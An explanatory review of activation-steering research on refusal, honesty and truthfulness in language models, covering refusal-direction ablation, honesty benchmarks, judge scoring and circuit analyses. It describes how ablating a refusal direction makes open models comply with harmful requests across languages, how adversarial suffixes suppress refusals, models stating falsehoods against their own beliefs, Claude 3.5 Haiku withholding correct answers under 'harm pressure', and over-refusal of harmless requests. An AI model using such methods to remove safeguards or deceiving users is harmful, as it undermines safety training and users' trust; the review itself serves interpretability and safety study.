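# Steering language models between honesty, refusal and compliance by editing their activations

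## How activation steering works and how its effects are scored

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal state or removes one component of that state. Some researchers call this activation engineering or representation engineering. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 130 papers and describes a two-step pipeline that identifies how the model represents a concept, then uses that knowledge to control the output. Steering has made chat models refuse harmless requests, answer harmful ones and give false answers in place of true ones. Researchers disagree about what such results reveal, and much of the disagreement is about how the edit works and how the replies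 were scored.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 48 in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Each block computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so the list behaves like a running total.

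Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. A prompt of twenty tokens in a 32-layer model therefore has 640 activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is also a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and steering assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the weak version (some concepts are directions) than for the strong one (all of them are). They pair it with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more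 concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. If that is right, moving an activation along one direction will usually move it along others too.

### Computing a vector and applying it

The commonest recipe is the difference in means. Run the model on prompts that bring out a behaviour and on contrasting prompts that do not, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, average each set, and subtract:

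r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The resulting vector r has two standard uses. Activation addition pushes an activation x along it, with α setting the steering strength:

x' = x + αr

Ablation deletes whatever part of x lies along r. Here x·r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates:

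x' = x − [(x·r) / (r·r)] r

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless prompts average (1, 1), so r = (3, 0). The two sets differ on the first coordinate and agree on the second, which carries something else, such as the topic. Consider a harmless prompt with activation x = (1.5, 2). Adding r with α = 1 gives (4.5, 2), which is a little beyond the harmful average on the first coordinate and unchanged on the second. Using α = 0.5 gives (3, 2). Ablating r from x instead subtracts (x·r)/(r·r) = 4.5/9 = 0.5 times r, which leaves (0, 2).

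Ablation moved the point to 0 on the first coordinate, past the harmless average of 1. It also moves a harmful prompt at (4.2, 0.5) to 0 on that coordinate, whereas subtracting r once would move that prompt to (1.2, 0.5), close to an ordinary harmless prompt. Unlike adding or subtracting r, ablation has no strength setting and erases all differences between prompts along r.

Later layers could write the erased component back in, so Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and token position. They add the vector at only one layer.

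What r represents depends on the layer and token position it is taken from. In an early layer, the model has had few chances to combine information across tokens, and near the end, few layers remain to act on a change. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a token in the middle of a request cannot reflect how the request ends. Arditi and colleagues therefore take activations from the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, which gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Using separate validation prompts, they keep the candidate that best suppresses refusal when ablated and best induces it when added, while disturbing other behaviour least. The published vector was therefore selected for its effect on behaviour, and most candidates did worse. This selection is legitimate because they test the vector on prompts outside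 the search.

Values of α can't be compared directly between papers. Arditi and colleagues add r at its natural length. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, first scale r to length one, so α alone sets the size of the push. (In the toy example, α = 1 with r and α = 3 with the unit vector are the same edit.) They use α = 100 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and α = 2.5 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. This gap reflects the larger activation values in Gemma models, not forty times as much resistance to steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. They set each push as a fraction of the activation's length and compare directions only at strengths that disturb the model's next-token predictions on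 unrelated Wikipedia text by the same amount, so that no direction looks better just because it was applied more strongly.

Steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, has its own direction and, for any given activation, a strength that is usually zero. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest, and some features are quite specific, such as one that is strongest on requests for exact predictions of the future. To steer the model, researchers add a feature's direction or subtract its contribution. Joad and colleagues, for instance, average the directions of ten refusal features into one steering vector. The sum only approximates the original activation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari,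 Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B, and the rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction.

### Reading a direction and writing it

Researchers can use a direction to predict something, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true, or to change the model's behaviour. To predict, they take the dot product of the direction with an activation and use the result as a score, and they call a direction used this way a probe. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they add it to the activation or ablate it. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, warned that a method that works well for prediction may not work well for changing behaviour. An accurate probe provides only the first of the four kinds of evidence they listed: correlation, manipulation,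 removal, and removal followed by restoration.

In the toy example, the best direction for a probe can be a worse one for steering. Suppose that within each set of prompts the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together (variances of 2 and 1, covariance of 1). Both sets still average 1 on the second coordinate, so on its own it is useless for telling them apart. It still helps a probe, because subtracting it cancels some of the scatter in the first coordinate. The best linear probe then points along (1, −1). With bell-shaped scatter, it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 98% of the time, against 93% for the direction of r. Steering along (1, −1) is worse than steering along r because half of the push goes into lowering the second coordinate, which has the same average for harmful and harmless prompts.

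Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three real models by moving gradually from the best-classifying direction to the difference in means. Probes reached the equivalent of 96 to 98% on that ranking measure near the best-classifying direction, but only 60 to 89% at the difference in means. For truthfulness, however, steering along the best probe direction moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference in means did, at equal disturbance. For positive versus negative sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference in means, which Sadeghi and Becker attribute largely to their having used different texts for probing and for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) had earlier reported that difference-in-means probes sort true from false statements about as accurately as logistic regression probes but have more causal influence on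 the model's outputs. The methods differ because logistic regression picks whatever direction best sorts the training examples, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, while the difference in means uses only the two averages.

Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly, then ranked its features by how closely each lined up with an existing truth probe and, separately, by how much the model's answer depended on it. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Ablating the shared features flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating equally large sets of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since features had to influence the answer to count as shared, so the 6% is the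 more informative figure. The flips did not make the model more accurate. In one run, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way.

Steering with the difference in means is not guaranteed to work. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an answer would be correct, and seven attempts to turn it into a steering direction, including the difference in means. None of the seven consistently changed the success rate on new questions, though the tests were small.

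### What counts as honest, truthful, refusing or complying

Truthfulness and honesty are easy to confuse. A model's answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. Suppose a model represents Sydney as the capital of Australia. If it answers "Sydney", the answer is honest but wrong. If it answers "Canberra" to mislead, the answer is truthful but dishonest. Researchers can score truthfulness with an answer key, but to score honesty they need evidence of what the model represents as true.

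Refusal means declining a request, wholly or in part, and compliance means doing what was requested, harmful or not. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) across 21 open models between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark but gave unsafe answers to 12% of the harmful ones. A steering vector said to increase refusal therefore needs testing on both harmless and harmful prompts.

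Some replies fall between refusal and compliance. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses four labels: complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal, and failure, which covers irrelevant or nonsensical output. The failure label deserves wider use in steering work, because strong steering can produce text that neither refuses nor complies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a string of caveats without content as refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. Both rules are sensible, though the opposite choices would also be reasonable.

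### Phrase lists and model judges

The simplest way to score refusal is to search replies for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They acknowledge that this cannot show whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful, so they add a separate classifier for harmful content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase lists as more reproducible than commercial judge models, and cites work in which they came close to human judgement on two sets of harmless prompts. But it also shows that they undercount refusals by a base model, which has not yet learned the stock phrases. The errors are larger in a mixed sample. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Nearly every reply the list flagged was a refusal, but it missed 41 of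 the 94 refusals, mostly indirectly worded ones.

This weakness can distort measurements of steering. If ablation stops the model from apologising but leaves it evasive, scoring with a phrase list counts the response as a successful jailbreak. If addition inserts an apology before a full answer, the same method counts the response as a refusal.

Most recent work uses another language model as the judge. Judges can follow a written rubric and handle odd wording, but their errors are harder to see. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight judge models the same replies and the same four-label rubric. One of the smaller judges never used the "compliance" label in 900 replies, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78% of them. Reported compliance varied between judges by a factor of 22 to 25 on the main sets of replies. Simply counting how often each label appears would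 expose the fault. Judges can also mistake answers for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that three human reviewers found a real answer in 27% of 500 replies that a small judge had labelled refusals.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several widely used safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy was often close to chance. People labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to suspicious cases and not to everything a model writes. The researchers attribute the low accuracy to attacks that distort the text, because the judges were trained on ordinary replies. A strong steering vector plausibly distorts the text too. If so, the judge's error rate changes with the steering strength α, and part of any curve of behaviour against α reflects judge error.

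### Answer keys and elicited beliefs

The usual test of truthfulness is multiple choice. Each question in TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite common misconceptions, lists one true answer among false ones, and the score depends on which the model rates most probable, so no judge is needed. But the test measures a preference among sentences someone else wrote, which may differ from what the model would write unprompted, and it cannot distinguish ignorance from dishonesty. Zou and colleagues demonstrated the second problem with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model. It scored 30% by the standard method, while a direction read from its activations picked the true answer in 66 to 70% of cases. They took this as a sign that the model often gave answers at odds with its internal representation of the truth. Steering directions can also overfit to the test. Sadeghi and Becker computed their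 truthfulness directions from TruthfulQA and tested them on other questions from the same set, and they caution that this cannot separate a gain in truthfulness from a better fit to that test.

The most direct test of honesty compares a model's statement with its belief. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press release. They also ask the same factual question neutrally three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the model's statement with its belief, counting a mismatch as a lie. Measuring honesty separately from accuracy proved useful, because across 27 models accuracy rose strongly with training compute while honesty, if anything,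 fell.

The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive replies and cases with no consistent belief do not count as lies. A vector that made a model dodge every awkward question would therefore raise its score without making it tell the truth more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases, so it scores 73%, yet no model in the comparison openly stated its belief more than 46% of the time. The automatic pipeline also agreed with manual labels on only 86% of a sample of 150, so small gains may not be real.

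Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question the more basic assumption that a belief elicited in one setting persists in another. When one MASK scenario cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent, it replied with stage directions, as if writing fiction, which MASK would score as a lie. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it maintained the claim so firmly that they interpreted the prompt as having changed its belief. Ren and colleagues had tried to exclude obvious role-play, and they report that models often admit afterwards to having lied, which supports their view. Neither side's evidence settles what a model represents as true while playing a role.

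Steering makes honesty harder to score, because the vector may change the model's belief as well as its statement. If steering makes a model both state a falsehood and represent it as true, the model will be scored as honest when researchers elicit its belief with the vector on, and as lying when they elicit it with the vector off. The fair approach is to elicit the belief both ways and report both results.

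## The view that one direction sets each behaviour

The simplest explanation of steering is that a model has one internal quantity for honesty and another for refusal, and that a steering vector raises or lowers one of them. If the later layers compute a score q = w·x from each activation x, where w is a fixed direction, and the behaviour depends on how large q is, then adding a steering vector r with strength α changes q by α(w·r), and ablating w sets q to zero.

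The narrow form of this claim is that the vector r that researchers find is the direction w that the model uses. The broad form is that only w matters, so many different vectors will work as long as each has a component along w. Researchers started with something close to the narrow form, but the 2026 evidence fits the broad form much better.

### Making a model lie and tell the truth again

For honesty, the idea goes back to Zou and colleagues. They gave a chat model true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. Each statement was the same under both instructions, so the difference in activations should mostly reflect the instruction rather than the topic. They recorded this difference at every token of the reply, reasoning that the model has to be honest or dishonest with each token it writes.

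They then flipped the sign of every second difference and reduced the differences to one direction by principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a cloud of points spreads most widely. This analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the shift that all the pairs share. Flipping half the differences turns that shared shift into a wide spread that the analysis can find. They call the result a reading vector. It distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new examples more than 90% of the time.

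Adding the reading vectors to the model's activations made it more honest, and subtracting them made it lie. When asked for the world's highest mountain, the model named Mount Everest, but it gave a false answer when the vectors were subtracted. When instructed to lie, it also gave a false answer, and adding the vectors made it name Everest again. Zou and colleagues report success in all the cases they tried, but they demonstrated the method on examples and did not measure a success rate. The restored true answer is stronger evidence of an effect on honesty than the induced lie, because a vector that merely damaged the model might produce falsehoods but would be unlikely to restore a true answer that the model had been told to hide.

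The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 31.0% without steering, 34.1% with the reading vector and 47.9% with a contrast vector. A contrast vector is the difference between the model's activations on a question when the prompt asks for a truthful answer and when it asks for an untruthful one. It is computed for each question and added to the activations. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 35.9%, 42.4% and 54.0% in the same three conditions. Telling the models to be truthful, without steering them, did not help.

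These scores support a single control less strongly than they seem to. The reading vector, which is the same for every question, raised the smaller model's score by only 3.1 points. The contrast vector raised it by 16.9 points, but the procedure computes a new vector for each question, and its direction can change between questions. A defender of the single control can reply with the broad form of the claim, that a vector fitted to the question acts on the same quantity more directly. The contrast vector also closed more than half of the gap between the smaller model's unsteered score and the 55 to 59% that Zou and colleagues got by reading a truth direction from its activations, a gap they attribute to dishonesty.

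Earlier the same year, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered models toward truthful answers more selectively. Each attention block has many heads that work in parallel. Li and colleagues trained a probe on every head of LLaMA-7B. The best probe sorted true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy, while many others did no better than chance. They then shifted the activations of only the 48 best heads toward truthful answers. This raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. Directions computed from TruthfulQA also improved LLaMA-7B's results on three other question sets, by 1.5 to 4.7 points.

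Li and colleagues concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single direction, because a second probe at right angles to the first also beat chance in the best head. The score rose and then fell as they steered more strongly, because greater truthfulness increasingly reduced helpfulness.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) later applied the principal-component method to MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. It computed an honesty direction at every layer and spread the steering over many layers, with most of it in the middle ones. In six of seven open models, this beat both no steering and steering at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score rose from 20.8 to 38.0. Steering at one layer lowered the scores of two Qwen models (from 27.0 to 24.4 in one of them), but it worked best on Mistral-7B,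 where it more than doubled the score. The scores cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used for tuning, so they probably slightly overstate the method's benefit. If honesty has a single control, its location in the network seems to vary considerably between models.

The direction may also vary with the task. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements depends strongly on the layer. It emerges in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks, and instructing the model to judge correctness changes it. These directions detect truth, and a model could still have a single control for honesty later in its computation. But these findings make it less likely that one fixed vector will work for every kind of question.

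### Removing refusal and inducing it

The evidence that one direction controls a behaviour is much stronger for refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and found such a direction in each. To test whether it was necessary for refusal, they gave the models 100 harmful requests. The unsteered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer, and a separate classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it while the models responded to 100 harmless requests that chat models normally answer, and the models refused these too. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These results imply that safety training of this kind is fragile against anyone who can edit a model's activations.

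Ablating the direction left most of the models' other abilities intact. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points.

Arditi and colleagues also found evidence that did not depend on steering. Certain strings of text, meaningless to a human reader, can stop a model refusing a request when added to the end of it. In Qwen 1.8B, activations on harmful requests normally align strongly with the refusal direction. Adding a random string of the same length left the alignment strong, but adding a string that stopped refusals reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. This suggests that the model uses the direction even when nobody is steering it, which steering alone cannot show, though the evidence comes from one string and one model.

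A direction that represented harm, which can trigger refusal, would pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency without representing refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues likewise call "refusal direction" a functional description and say that the directions might stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. The yoga reply fits the harm reading because the model justified its refusal by citing a danger, but this is weak evidence, since chat models often give such a reason when they refuse. Arditi and colleagues also describe their work as an existence proof, which leaves open how many other directions would have the same effect.

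If one direction controls refusal, ablating a vector computed from English prompts should also reduce refusals in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this with 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Ablating the English vector raised compliance in all of them. Ablating vectors computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, raising compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models normally refuse. The vectors from different languages were also roughly parallel, which supports even the narrow form of the claim.

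The exception was Yoruba, in which three models complied with 57 to 83% of harmful requests before any steering. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and found that the refusal direction is universal only to a degree. Vectors from languages with at least partial safety training transferred broadly, but vectors from languages in which the model was strongly misaligned did not reliably change refusal in any language. This is only weak evidence against the view, because where a model rarely refuses harmful prompts, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts contains little refusal to extract.

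A more serious limit is that one direction may not control every kind of refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) steered with one, two, three and five directions at a time to find the point after which more directions stopped helping. One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests in both models they tested, and directions from different statistical methods worked about equally well. But when they instructed the models to refuse every request, even five directions could not reliably control the refusals. Ablation left these refusals in place in Llama-3.1-8B and damaged the text in Qwen2.5-3B.

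Part of that contrast may come from the method, because the directions for general refusal were built from pairs of replies and those for safety refusal from pairs of prompts. But the difference in method does not explain why the directions that suppressed safety refusals also did little to suppress refusals that the model was instructed to give. The view is therefore best limited to refusals that safety training produces, since a model that declines because its instructions tell it to may be using something other than the same direction.

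### Different vectors, the same route

These experiments change the activation and look at the reply. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces how the change produces the reply inside Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In the first two models, it compares refusal vectors from three methods. One uses the difference in means, and the other two train a vector directly. Next-token prediction adjusts the vector until the model gives high probability to sample replies that show the behaviour. Preference optimisation adjusts it until the model favours such a reply over one that differs only in that behaviour.

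To trace a vector's effect, they treated the model as a network of connections between its blocks. For each connection, they estimated how far the next token would shift toward the steered reply if only that connection carried its steered value. The connections that matter most form a circuit. They checked each circuit by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About a tenth of the connections, for example 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, preserved 85% of the effect, while those outside the circuit preserved almost none of it.

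The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90%, measured as a share of the smaller one. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large preserved less than 10%.

Vectors this different can have the same effect. Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the later layers use only the first, so w = (1, 0, 0). One method finds the vector (1, 2, 0) and another finds (1, 0, 2). Their cosine similarity is 1/5 = 0.2, yet adding either one raises w·x by exactly 1, because they differ only in coordinates that the later layers do not use. Many entries in the real vectors also seem to have little effect. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and the remaining entries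 overlapped across the three methods far more than expected by chance. This counts against the narrow form of the claim, at least in these models, and supports the broad one. Joad and colleagues reached a similar result with vectors for 11 categories of refusal, which also acted as one control.

The other main result is that steering depends less on attention scores than on the content that attention copies. An attention block computes both the content it copies from earlier tokens and the scores that determine how much each of those tokens counts. Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered values, at every layer and for every new token. This reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average across harmful and harmless prompts in the three models, and by at most 15% in any single case. Freezing the copied content instead reduced it by 64%.

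The vector barely changes which parts of the request the model draws on. It mostly changes what passes along existing routes, as one would expect if steering amplifies a signal rather than making the model read the request differently. The meaningless strings that Arditi and colleagues studied do work through attention. The heads that normally write to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The two manipulations enter the model in very different ways but both change refusal, which suggests that they affect a common quantity later in the model, although the two groups studied different models.

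Cheng and colleagues also translated what the vector adds to individual attention heads into words from the model's vocabulary. For some heads, the words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never", while for others they were connected with harm. The vector therefore seems to mix refusal with harmfulness, so Arditi and colleagues' doubt about what it means remains.

The 90% overlap is also less decisive than it looks. All three vectors were added at the same layer, so their effects had to reach the output through the same later blocks. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts on which steering had flipped the reply, so the vectors led to much the same outputs, and one would expect them to share the last steps. They studied only refusal. A circuit for an unrelated behaviour, such as cheerfulness, would help to separate the parts specific to refusal from those that any effective vector at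 that layer would use. Vectors that share a circuit could also send different signals through it, so the overlap does not show that a single direction controls refusal.

### What the view predicts

One prediction is that steering controls refusal smoothly. Requests start at different values of q, and the model refuses once q passes some threshold. As steering strength grows, borderline requests should cross the threshold first and the rest later, so the refusal rate should climb steadily until the steering is strong enough to make the model's output incoherent. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) offers some support. Its method rotates the activation within a plane that contains the refusal direction, keeping the activation's length fixed. As the angle changed, Qwen2.5-7B's replies to one harmful request went from plain refusal to a hedged fictional example and then to open compliance.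 Rotating further produced a reply that condemned the request and offered something constructive. The first three replies fit smooth control well enough, but the fourth looks more like a different way of answering than a different amount of refusal.

Sadeghi and Becker studied a related behaviour and found a pattern that fits the threshold idea more closely, in which steering mainly changed the cases nearest the boundary. They steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions that the models got wrong. "I don't know" replies rose by 18 to 44 points where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

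The view also predicts that steering one behaviour will have little effect on others. Adding αr to steer refusal changes the honesty quantity by α(w_h·r), where w_h is the direction that the later layers read for honesty. This change should be small because unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular. An honesty vector should likewise have little effect on refusals. The fall in TruthfulQA accuracy after refusal ablation does not fit this prediction well.

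Finally, if this view is right, any good vector should have the same effect. This prediction is empty if "good" means "steers well", and "good" can't mean "detects the behaviour well" because Sadeghi and Becker's best truth detectors steered truthfulness poorly. A fairer test would take two vectors from different methods, adjust their strengths until they produce the same refusal rate, and then compare their other effects. If q is all that matters, the two vectors should flip the same requests and have similar side effects. If they flip different requests, at least one is acting on something besides q.

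## The view that separate internal signals compete

A model's reply may instead depend on which of two opposing signals is stronger. On this view, a harmful request produces one signal that favours answering and another that favours declining. Steering strengthens one or weakens the other, but both remain in the model.

A model's replies alone can hardly show whether two internal signals compete or a single one controls the reply. If the signal for answering has strength a, the signal for declining has strength b, and the reply depends only on b − a, then that difference behaves exactly like one quantity that steering raises or lowers. To find evidence of competition, researchers therefore have to look inside the model, find both signals, change one and show that the other was active all along.

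### Wrong answers for users with harmful purposes

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each and gave them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. It answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a sentence before each question in which the user stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). They call this effect harm pressure.

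A model that always hid the right answer would score about 0%, and one that guessed would score about 50%. The score therefore can't show whether Claude was withholding the right answers or had lost track of them. To find out, Goel and colleagues used a trained dictionary to decompose its activations into features. One feature is normally active on the tokens of the correct answer. Under harm pressure this feature was weaker overall, but in 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct answer than on the wrong one. So for most questions, the model still represented the right answer but gave a different one.

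The cause turned out to lie in the attention heads that select the answer. A head computes a list of numbers called a query from the token it is working on, and another called a key from each token it can look at. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention score. The head turns its scores into weights that add up to one and copies content from each token in proportion to its weight. Because an activation is roughly a sum of features, a score is roughly a sum over pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side:

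score ≈ Σ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × m_ij

The head's parameters determine each number m_ij. A pair increases attention to a token if its m_ij is positive and decreases it if negative.

On an ordinary question, the query side carries a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer and the key side carries a "correct answer" feature. These features interact strongly and positively, so the head attends to the right option and copies its letter forward. When the question has a harmful purpose, that interaction remains, but a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect" also becomes active on the query side. In ordinary text, this feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It interacts negatively with harm-detection features on the key side, at 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random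 pairs. It barely interacts with the "correct answer" feature, so it pushes attention away from what looks harmful, whether or not it is correct.

Some invented numbers show how the two interactions combine. Suppose the "correct answer" pair adds 2 to the right option's score and nothing to the wrong one's. The right option then gets 88% of the head's attention. If the harm pair then subtracts 2.4 from the right option and 0.2 from the wrong one, the scores become −0.4 and −0.2, and the right option gets only 45%. The harm pair has to subtract more from the right option, because subtracting the same amount from both would leave the attention weights unchanged. A larger subtraction from the right option seems plausible, since that answer is the one that would help the user do harm.

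The real heads behaved much like this. Under harm pressure they gave both options similar attention, often slightly more to the wrong one. This rules out the heads selecting the right answer and a later layer swapping it. It also means the model can give a wrong answer without planning to deceive, because a head fails to find the right one. The answer is still dishonest by the definition used here, because it differs from what the model represents as true.

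### Restoring the right answer

Goel and colleagues tested their account by steering. Subtracting the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Subtracting it only from the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. This is stronger evidence for their account, because editing the queries can change only where those heads attend. They found and tested the feature on the same 129 questions, so the 93% figure may be somewhat high.

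A second intervention is harder to explain with a single control than the first, in which changing one feature was enough to reverse the behaviour. Goel and colleagues left the refuse-and-redirect feature alone and strengthened a harm-detection feature on the wrong option, so that it looked more harmful to the model. Accuracy rose to 81%. If a single control ran from answering to withholding, more perceived harm should have led to more withholding. Competition inside the heads would produce the observed result, because attention now shifts away from the wrong option as well.

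The reverse edit should work too. In the invented example, removing the harm signal from the right option raises its share of attention to 90%. In the real model, weakening the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not consistently undo the effect. Goel and colleagues do not establish the cause of this asymmetry but suggest some possible reasons. The harm signal may build up over many layers, whereas steering at a single layer disables refuse-and-redirect. Several harm features may need suppressing before the ranking of the two options changes. The part of each activation that the dictionary misses also interacts with the refusal feature. The presence of several harm features would fit the asymmetry well, since adding one strong feature can make an option look harmful, while removing one leaves the others.

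They ask readers to treat the work like "preliminary experiments" shared at a lab meeting, and it covers one model, whose weights Anthropic has not released. The base model, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant, scored 100% under the same pressure, and they do not know whether later training built the mechanism or connected an existing one to new situations. They also saw signs of similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms and the model sent them to a doctor, and when users asked for a fake invoice and it offered a template for a real one.

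### Signals that hold refusal back

In Claude, a refusal signal interferes with answering. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that answering interferes with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They used 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also wrote an open version of each without the answer options. The model often refused the open versions. It almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, and its accuracy on them was about the same whether or not it usually refused the open version.

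On open questions, the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, that probability stayed near zero, and the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18. For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. An instruction to answer with a letter was enough to suppress the refusal token, wherever the instruction appeared in the prompt.

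Epifantsev and colleagues tested for competition by ablating the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused in open form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little.

Some of that rise is automatic, because probabilities add up to one and every other token gains when the letter loses. But if all the others had gained in proportion, the refusal token would have reached only about 0.012. The ablation therefore seems to release something that favours refusal, but the effect is small. At 0.05 the model is still far from refusing, and the refusal token can be a common word like "I", which also begins many sentences that aren't refusals. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

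Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, report a more direct opposition in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages. Each token passes through a few of the model's many specialised feed-forward blocks, called experts. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each block raised or lowered the refusal token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. In the last layer, the experts raised it by 9.5 and the attention block lowered it by 8.9, while the other layers contributed almost nothing.

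Halving the output of that attention block made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The model started refusing only 1 of 35 harmless requests, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 9%. Doubling the experts' output instead more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies. Weakening the opposing signal therefore did much less damage to the model than strengthening the refusal signal, as one would expect if the refusal signal was already present but suppressed.

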